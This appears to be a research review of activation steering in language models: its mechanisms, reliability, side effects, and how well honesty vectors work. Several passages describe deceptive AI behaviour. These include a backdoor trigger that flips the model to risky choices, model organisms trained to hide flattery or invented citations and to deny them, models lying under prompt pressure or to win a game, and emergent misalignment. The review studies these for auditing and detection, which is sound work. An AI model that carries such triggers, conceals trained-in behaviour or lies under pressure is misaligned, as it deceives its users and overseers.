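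Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option in a range of scenarios, without ever labelling the options as risky. Afterwards the model could identify itself as a risk-taker. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and measured the add-on's contribution at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along a single direction. When the researchers trained one constant vector instead of the add-on, it produced the same generalisation at least as well.

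*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests why training produces this solution. If all the training examples share a theme, a model can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time, and the examples don't penalise it for doing so in other contexts.

Adding the same vector to every prompt can still produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on a backdoor, where the model should choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger and the safe one if it doesn't. They added the same vector to the last token in both cases, and the model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

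They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the query at the last token, so that heads attend to any trigger present and copy information that favours risk. When the team restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The attention pattern therefore matters a great deal here, though it hardly mattered for refusal. The new behaviour was also narrow. Both the steered and the fine-tuned models did worse than the original on questions about whether they had a backdoor.

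*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives an even clearer case, using cues, which are hints in a prompt that favour a particular answer. The vector was the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned and an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on prompts without cues. Adding it to the unmodified model at layer 12 made the model follow cues 87% of the time, compared with 18% both with a random vector and without steering. Since the vector came from prompts without cues, it can't have contained the answer that any cue favoured, so the model must have taken that answer from the prompt.

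### Where a prompt-specific reason would have to come from

A vector that is the same for every prompt can't contain a reason specific to one of them. Its mutual information with the prompt, the measure used in the first section, is zero because a constant has no uncertainty to reduce. The selective rules in the previous section vary the size of the shift, but only according to where each token's activation already lies along the vector.

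Suppose a steered model refuses to help with a chemical synthesis because the product is a nerve agent. Information about the product has to come from the prompt, and later layers have to combine it with the vector. The vector could contribute a general consideration, such as a low tolerance for danger, or it could make those layers rely more on information they already had. If the vector only triggers a refusal, the model has no reason for refusing that is specific to the prompt.

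In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a model's later computation uses an edited value. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation that encoded part of the current state, but left the written token unchanged. If the model used the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value and reach a different state. It did this 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

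This result passes the second test for a represented rationale, because the edit changed a piece of information and the model's next step followed from the new information.

Shih and colleagues contrast it with function vectors, which are closely related to trait vectors and are made by averaging attention-head outputs over demonstrations of a task. One function vector made Llama translate English words into Spanish, and another made Qwen put verbs into the past tense. These vectors were respectively 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations with correct demonstrations and activations with scrambled ones. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. Copying in the complete activation from a correct demonstration at the same single layer didn't work either.

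Two further experiments on these tasks examined what later layers do with an added vector. In the first, the team added a vector and subtracted it some layers later. The effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. It should have survived earlier subtraction too if the layers in between had used the vector to set up a representation of the task. In the second, the team changed which output labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models adapted to the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them and partly stayed attached to the old words.

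Large function vectors therefore seem to work more through their continued presence in the network than by setting up a state that the model then reasons from. This may not hold for trait vectors, because the main comparison covers one task and one layer in each model and intervenes at a single token, while trait steering usually changes every token and the trait may have no single location. The add-and-subtract experiment would be easy to run on an honesty vector, and it would show whether anything that could serve as a reason remains after the vector is subtracted.

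### Models that correct themselves

The steering vector doesn't delete the prompt, so later layers can still use the original question. Occasionally this is enough for a model to return to that question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated sparse autoencoder features. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sound explanation of probability.

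Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of the 4,877 responses from Llama-3.3-70B and in under 1% of those from four smaller Llama and Gemma models. None occurred in 7,892 responses without steering. The count includes only restarts stated explicitly in the response, so it misses any silent recoveries. The large model's training also differs from that of the others, so its size may not explain the higher rate.

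Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so a restart doesn't show that the model detects the steering. An unsteered copy of the model, given the opening of an off-topic response to continue, corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Steering seems to make a restart less likely and less successful once the off-topic text is there.

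It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart, since the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after real corrections with steered continuations of an equally long on-topic passage. The text after real corrections scored 54.5 for relevance, the continuations scored 30.4, and steered text with no such passage scored 8.7. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The remainder may come from internal mechanisms or from the wording of the correction. It may also be inflated, because the team used only episodes in which the correction had already improved the answer.

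Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to these restarts. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with on-topic and off-topic text cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features didn't reduce successful restarts. Prompting the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart to 31.7%.

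Models can learn to detect steering without becoming resistant to it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when a vector had been added, and the best result was 95.5% detection on new concepts, with no false alarms when no vector was added. The models were easier to steer than before training.

### Steering on stronger models

If larger models recover more often, steering might eventually stop working. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering must be strong enough to overcome the model's recovery but weak enough to leave the text coherent, and that this range is shrinking. The author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models did so, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The range also narrowed with model size on two further questions, which were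 tried only on the three smaller models.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report a similar decline. They steered refusal in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

With x in billions of parameters, y falls from about 0.21 to 0.09 and then to 0.08. One proposed explanation is that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the vector. But the curve is weak evidence for a scaling law because it has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models. Even if the curve is accurate, it levels off after 13 billion parameters and doesn't predict that steering will fail.

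Other studies found, by contrast, that steering had stronger effects in larger models. Billa steered five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As model size increased, the average effect more than tripled and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, though that number stopped rising after 2.8 billion parameters. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering affected jailbreak success more in larger models.

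The caracara result may have more to do with facts than with steering. Commenters on the post objected that the experiment used a very simple method, and one reported no clear limit for a different method on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard target, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly, and noted that more elaborate interventions seem to work on leading Claude models. The author still worried about the trend across model sizes. A proper test of that trend would steer the same trait in every model, choose the layer and strength separately for each, and include models far stronger than those in these comparisons.

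## How far steering effects hold across traits and prompts

Most steering results are averages over a set of test prompts. An average can show that a vector has an effect, but anyone who wants to rely on the vector, or to infer something about the model from it, also needs to know how often it fails and whether it works outside the setting it came from.

### Measuring reliability

Reliability is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that (A) is the honest answer to a question and (B) the dishonest one. Just before the model answers, it computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and the difference between the two logits measures its leaning:

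m = logit(A) − logit(B)

The effect of steering on a prompt is the change in m, the natural log of the odds of the honest answer over the dishonest one. A change of +1.2 multiplies those odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The average effect is the mean change over all prompts. Researchers also count the "anti-steerable" prompts, on which steering lowers m. The table uses invented numbers for two vectors meant to make a model more honest.

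| Prompt | m without steering | Change from vector 1 | Change from vector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| 3 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| 5 | +1.5 | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| Average | −0.5 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

Both vectors have an average effect of +1.2 and raise the number of honest answers from two to three, so these two measures can't distinguish them. But vector 1 pushes the model away from honesty on two of the five prompts, the same two that the model answered honestly without steering.

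Free-form answers have no fixed pair of tokens to compare, so researchers use a judge to score both the trait and coherence at the same steering strength.

To measure transfer, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, plot the average m against the steering strength and take the slope of the best-fitting line, s, as the vector's steerability. They then compare a vector from one setting with a vector made for the setting where they test it:

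relative steerability = s(vector from setting 1, tested in setting 2) / s(vector from setting 2, tested in setting 2)

A value of 1 means that the borrowed vector works as well as the one made for the new setting.

### The 2024 generalisation study

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on individual prompts, whereas earlier work had mostly reported average effects on prompts like the ones that produced the vector. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with difference-of-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. The effect varied widely from prompt to prompt in every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts.

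Some of this variation came from the answer format, which explained a large part of it in some datasets. The team had shuffled the options so that the desired answer was "A" as often as "B" in the data used to make each vector, which should have stopped the vector from simply encoding a letter. Even so, the vector for one dataset on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) worked better when the desired answer was "B", and the vector for a dataset on self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Most vectors also worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No".

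If a vector made the model represent accepting correction as the better course, the model should lean towards that option whichever letter labels it. The part of the effect that depends on the letter must have another cause.

The vectors did better when the team changed the surrounding prompt by adding instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the average effect was weaker, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This correlation was weak, but it is a concern because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

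The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset combines a concept with a set of questions, so a low score might mean that models don't represent the concept along one direction, or just that the questions were poor.

### Predicting which vectors will work

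Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the activations used to compute each vector to look for the cause. They tested 36 of these multiple-choice datasets on the same Llama model, and steering again had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

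The steering vector v is the average of the differences, d_i, within the individual contrast pairs. Braun and colleagues measured how well these differences agree with it:

agreement = average of cos(d_i, v) over all pairs

Suppose half the activation differences point east and half point north. Their average points north-east and has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so it matches none of them closely. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the differences can scatter more widely and the cosines can be much lower. Datasets whose differences agreed more in direction had larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts, on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

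The separation between the two sets of activations also predicted how well steering worked. To measure this, the team projected the activations onto the line between the two means and divided the gap between the means by the spread around them. In the datasets where steering worked well, the two sets formed tight, separate clusters, while in the others they overlapped.

Collecting more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. Vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 training examples were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99, so the poor vectors' directions had already stabilised. Changing the wording of the training prompts didn't help either. Seven formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a ready-made answer, often produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. None was clearly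 better than the rest.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to the method, arguing that adding one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The evidence fits this explanation, but it would also fit if a dataset grouped several different behaviours under one name. In either case, low agreement is a sign that the vector may not correspond to one thing in the model. Measuring agreement requires only the activations used to build the vector, but the evidence for this check so far comes from one small model answering multiple-choice questions.

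### Personalities, public figures and writing styles

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) makes the broadest comparison across kinds of behaviour in free-form text. Bas and Novak built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from 200 examples, and added them at layer 15. For comparison, they instead told the same model whom to be or how to behave. A judge scored how strongly the responses showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

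| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth group, formatting habits, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than prompting at capital letters.

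Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes dispositions but can't supply knowledge. Imitating Marie Curie takes facts about her life and field of research, and adding a vector doesn't make the model use those facts if nothing in the prompt has done so. This agrees with the previous section's point that the specific content of a response has to come from something other than a constant vector. But they used one layer for everything, and their evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a different layer would suit public figures better.

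The steered personality scores also came with lower text quality. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44.0. These averages appear to include settings that were too strong. As strength increased, trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. A careful choice of strength would therefore have lowered coherence less, but a judge may also score a caricature of extraversion higher than a believable extravert.

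Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045). This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Braun and colleagues divided the gap by the spread, so a wide gap between two widely spread clusters didn't count as good separation. They also predicted the change that steering caused, whereas Bas and Novak predicted the final trait score, which can be high because the model already shows the trait.

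Personality looks much harder to steer in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), which studied the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Llama 3.3 70B filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The team then recorded the model's activations as it answered other questions in character, and used linear regression to find the directions that best predicted the five trait scores.

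These directions worked well as probes, cleanly separating adjectives associated with a high score on a trait from those associated with a low one, although the training had used no lists of such adjectives. They were weaker as steering vectors. When the model had to choose the five statements out of ten that suited it best, the extraversion vector steadily shifted its choices from introverted statements to extraverted ones. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect in either direction. The team also saw little change in open-ended answers, though they judged this by reading the outputs rather than scoring them.

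The Bayesian account of steering predicts that the prompt would override the vector here. A description of a character is strong evidence, and the team couldn't raise the steering strength enough to outweigh it without producing gibberish. The effect on open-ended answers may have been weak partly because the team added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, so this result doesn't show that personality steering fails in free text generally.

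The use of regression may also explain why good probes made weaker steering vectors. In ordinary least squares, the direction is

w = Σ⁻¹k

where k is the direction in which activations move, on average, as the trait score rises, and Σ describes how activations vary overall. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction away from irrelevant variation, which improves prediction. But the tilted direction is no longer the one in which the model's activations move when it takes on the trait, so adding it may push them somewhere the later layers don't treat as a change in personality.

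In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing style in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They chose the layer and strength that produced the style most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. In both models, the easiest styles to produce included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and both formal and informal tone. The hardest included rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration. The researchers suggest that vectors work best for styles that a model uses often and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, and a vector that pushes every token equally cannot single those out.

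They then applied the vectors to two practical tasks, summarising documents and writing emails, instead of short general questions. Many styles became much weaker, particularly in summaries, where the model may have less room for a personal style. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. Some of the loss is probably an artefact, because the team had picked each setting for scoring well on the original questions, which inflates the original scores, and because the two kinds of task had different judges.

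### Several vectors at once

In practice, a model might need to be formal, brief and critical at the same time. Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining vectors. With only two vectors, every method weakened the traits, by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100. In Llama, the method that preserved the most style left coherence at 56.0, while the method with the highest coherence, 94.5, lost 25.7 points of style. With four vectors on the practical tasks, most methods produced no overall trace of the requested styles.

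For the method that kept the text most coherent, part of this decline follows from the arithmetic. It scales each of the n vectors to length 1, averages them and multiplies by a fixed strength c:

h′ = h + (c/n)·(v̂₁ + … + v̂ₙ)

With n vectors, each is applied at strength c/n, so each of four vectors gets a quarter of the strength it would have alone. If the vectors are perpendicular, their combined length is c/√n, which also shrinks as traits are added. This would explain why coherence improved with more traits. A larger c would test the method more fairly but would reduce some of that coherence.

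Even a well-balanced sum of two trait vectors may not be the right vector for the combination. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, scored over 2,100 fictional characters on eight dimensions from Jung's theory of personality. For a pair of dimensions, they built a joint vector from the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores, then tried to reconstruct it as a weighted sum of the two single-dimension vectors. The matching pair gave a better reconstruction than unrelated pairs, but a substantial part of the joint vector was left over in all three models. The team hasn't tested whether the leftover part affects behaviour.

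### Steering compared with prompting

If a written instruction gets better results, there is little practical reason to steer a model towards a trait. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

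score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response scores 0 if any part of its score is 0, so a fluent essay about the right concept scores 0 if it ignores the user's request. Prompting averaged 0.894, a difference-of-means vector 0.239 and a sparse autoencoder feature 0.165. The best steering method, which trains a single vector to both detect and produce a concept, reached 0.543. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as difference-of-means vectors but scored 0.098 when used for steering, which fits the pattern in the Big Five experiment.

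The result is weaker evidence against trait steering than it first appears. The concepts were labels of sparse autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are skewed towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Making a model more agreeable is a different task from getting it to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about something else.

Some later replies improved the steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most autoencoder features either respond to a concept in the input or influence the output, and few do both. Keeping only features with a strong influence on the output nearly tripled the autoencoder score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also supports using autoencoders, with a separate strength for each feature. *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) reported a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations and beats prompting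 on two parts of the benchmark. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

Other replies suggest that whether steering or prompting works better depends on the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting at the most general level but fell well behind as the target became more specific, while prompting worked about equally well at all three levels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) introduced a method that beat the other steering methods in all 12 of its comparisons. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method outperformed prompting on truthfulness, Big Five personality and emotion in all three models.

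These results are consistent with Bas and Novak's split between general dispositions and specific content. They are also a reason not to cite the 2025 result as proof that prompting is better for traits. The comparison between steering and prompting matters less for an auditor, because a vector can be useful for intervening on a model's internal state even when an instruction would change the behaviour more.

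### Side effects

A vector that reliably produces its trait can also change other behaviours. For example, making a model concise can make it seem less expert. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and a judge scored the responses from 1 to 4 on all 67. In each model, about 50 of the behaviours had a vector that reliably produced them.

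Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Steering towards ordinary traits, even an output style, can also weaken safety behaviour such as refusal.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors made the model either more expansive, with more initiative and fuller explanations, or more terse. Length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involved more than word count. This complicates the third test for a represented rationale, because a vector labelled "thoroughness" might change many of the model's other answers just by making it more expansive. Those changes would not be evidence that the model represents a reason.

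The cosine similarity between two vectors can't predict side effects well, because it is the same whichever trait is steered, and side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among trait pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and low similarity to the refusal direction did not guarantee that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

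Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They learn a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steered layer, and train a probe r_j at the later layer for each behaviour j. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

M̂_ij = (W·v_i)·r_j

The matrix estimates what the added vector becomes a few layers later, and the probe tests whether the result looks like behaviour j. The formula uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, so swapping the behaviours can change its value.

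Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was correct in 50% to 58%. The method predicted size less well, and how easily a behaviour usually changes under any vector was a better predictor of which effects would be largest, though measuring that requires other steering runs. Overall, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, so the method can help decide what to test first but cannot replace the tests. Replacing the matrix's estimate of the change in activations with the actual change under steering made little difference, so most of the error seems to come from the probes.

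## Whether one honesty vector works on different kinds of lying

Herbster and colleagues built their honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a model either admits a mistake or hides it. Models can also lie because they are prompted to, because lying wins a game, or because they were trained to conceal something. If the vector changes how a model reports what it thinks, it should work in those cases too. The team tested this on Llama-3.3-70B, using the layer and strengths they had already chosen on their own scenarios.

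### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty means saying what one believes, even if the belief is wrong. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is being honest when it answers "Sydney". If a prompt pressures it to contradict that belief and it answers "Canberra", it is being dishonest, even though the answer is correct. TruthfulQA, the test behind the early results on truthfulness, mainly measures accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lies less.

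*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. For each factual claim, the model gets a neutral question and a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. The test measures honesty by comparing the model's two answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth. Most leading models of early 2025 did well on truthfulness tests but often lied under this pressure. The benchmark treats the answer a model gives without pressure to lie as its belief, which is a much weaker standard than the tests for representation in the first section.

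A model can also mislead by concealing a great deal without asserting anything false, as Anthropic researchers note in their work on lie detection. MASK scores only what the model asserts, whereas Herbster and colleagues count omissions as dishonest in their own scenarios. An auditor will usually care about both false assertions and omissions.

### Lying on instruction and lying to win

The table gives the main results. The AuditBench range covers both steering rules and two groups of models.

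| Test | Source of the dishonesty | Measure | No steering | Target rule | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Pressure in the prompt | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | Winning a game | Wins for the other side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Training to conceal a behaviour | Behaviours discovered | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Emergent misalignment | Narrow training, plus pressure in the prompt | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

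On MASK, fixed addition scored 77.1%, between the two selective rules. The gains were largest on well-known facts and facts given in the prompt, and smaller on statistics. The vector also raised MASK honesty on Qwen3.6-27B. None of the 50 training scenarios resembles a factual quiz, so this is good evidence that the vector does more than make a model admit mistakes.

The gain in honesty came with a large drop in Llama's MMLU score under the target rule at this setting, so a model steered this way may be more willing to say what it thinks but also wrong more often.

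As in the original scenarios, part of the improvement may come from applying the vector to the prompt, which could weaken the prompt's effect on the model. A model that ignores the pressure to lie gives its usual answer, which MASK counts as its belief. Researchers could test this explanation with instructions unrelated to honesty, such as writing in rhyme or avoiding a certain word. If the steered model ignores those as well, the vector is weakening the effect of instructions in general.

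Among Us is a social game in which hidden impostors try to win without the other players, the crewmates, working out who they are. Lying in the group discussions helps the impostors, and language models playing that role lie without being told to. Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors towards honesty and did not steer the crewmates. The crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with reflection.

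An impostor can lose by playing badly as well as by being honest, so the win rate is an indirect measure of honesty. The team left fixed addition out of this test for that reason, arguing that the selective rules don't measurably harm the model's abilities. The AlpacaEval results on Llama roughly support this for reflection but not for the target rule, so reflection's 80% is better evidence of honesty than the target rule's 95%. Steering the crewmates with the same vector would help to separate honesty from worse play, since crewmates have little reason to lie and any fall in their win rate would reflect worse play. Counting the impostors' false statements would be a more direct test.

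### Confessing to a trained-in behaviour

An alignment auditor is most interested in a model that has learned something bad and hides it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, for testing audit methods. Each is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

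The team gave the models these behaviours in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as fictional evaluation reports, that described PRISM-4 as having the behaviour. The team then trained all the models not to confess. One version of this training only had them imitate evasive replies, while a harsher version also penalised confessions.

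An investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then tries to find the behaviour. It can always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in each experiment it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses. A judge counts the run as a success if any guess describes the hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

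One of the tools shows the agent a normal reply and a steered reply to each message. The original honesty vector came from a single contrast pair, two transcripts that differ only in the assistant's last message. The team took the activations at the last token, computed a separate vector for each target model, and added it at layer 40. They also built a second vector from pairs in which the model's reply began either with the opening of a confession or with something bland. The second vector was among the more useful tools that work on a model's internals, but the honesty vector lowered the agent's success rate across all the models to 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% without any extra tool. The models steered with the honesty vector often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

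Herbster and colleagues replaced the original honesty vector with their own and tested it on the models trained on documents. They report that the agent found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs with the new vector, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% with no steering. For document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, the latest AuditBench paper reports lower figures of about 29% with honesty steering and 40.2% with no extra tool. Herbster and colleagues' higher figures for these two conditions may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. With either set of figures, the agent did worse with the original vector than with no steering, and succeeded roughly twice as often with the new one.

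Still, the new vector isn't clearly better than the best method that doesn't change activations, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolded text completion. A helper model writes up to 100 openings of ordinary text, and the target model continues them outside the chat format. This method found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training and 82.6% on those with the harsher kind.

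Honesty steering may work for the same reason text completion does. These models were trained on thousands of documents describing PRISM-4's behaviour, so text completion can reveal that behaviour by getting them to reproduce the documents. A model that reproduces a correct description from its training isn't necessarily reporting on itself. The models trained on conversations would make a better test because their training data never described their behaviour, but they are much harder to audit. With the harsher anti-confession training, no tool in the original benchmark beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points on them. A vector that worked on these models would be much stronger evidence that steering can make a model report what it has learned about itself.

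### A model made broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. Herbster and colleagues produced it in Llama with risky financial data. The share of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 40.7%, and honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The unmodified model scored 53.6% in the earlier MASK test, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The honesty vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's MASK honesty to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with reflection, both well above the score before fine-tuning.

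The share of misaligned responses fell only to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with reflection. A model can be honest about having bad aims, so there was no reason to expect the misalignment to disappear. An auditor shouldn't treat a high honesty score as evidence that steering has made such a model safe.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. But a vector can work without matching the direction the model now uses, as Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors suggest. Extracting a new honesty vector from the misaligned model and comparing the two would show whether the direction rotated. Either way, an auditor who does not trust a fine-tuned model to produce honest examples for a contrast set can take the vector from an earlier version. The fine-tuning in both experiments was fairly light, though, and the vector might not work after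 a long training run.

### Why other studies found weaker effects

In November 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models*. According to a summary in the monthly review *AI Safety at the Frontier*, honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. The best single method was to fine-tune models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception, using data unrelated to the tests. This raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts brought it to 65%.

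Herbster and colleagues report in their comparison that their vector reduced dishonest answers by 60%, while steering in the Anthropic study reduced them by 15%. By the same measure, fine-tuning in that study reduced them by 34%, and fine-tuning with prompts by 52%. These percentages come from different models and different lies, so we can't use them to tell which method is best. To find out, someone would have to test the new vector on Anthropic's dishonest models, or honesty fine-tuning on the four tests above.

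Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, found inconsistent effects on MASK in seven smaller models. They compared steering at a single layer with spreading the steering across the network in a bell-shaped pattern:

strength at layer l = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer with the strongest steering and σ controls how widely the steering spreads. The table shows the honesty scores.

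| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Steering at one layer made the Llama and Mistral models more honest, had no effect on the smallest Qwen model and made the other two Qwen models less honest. The results were this mixed even though the team had chosen the layer and strength using a quarter of MASK itself. Spreading the steering across layers made every model more honest, but Mistral improved more with one layer.

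Góral and colleagues also fine-tuned the models by training adapters on the same honest and dishonest targets. The 8-billion-parameter Llama then scored 28.2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 29.8, both lower than with the spread-out steering. Whether fine-tuning beats steering evidently depends a great deal on how well researchers do each.

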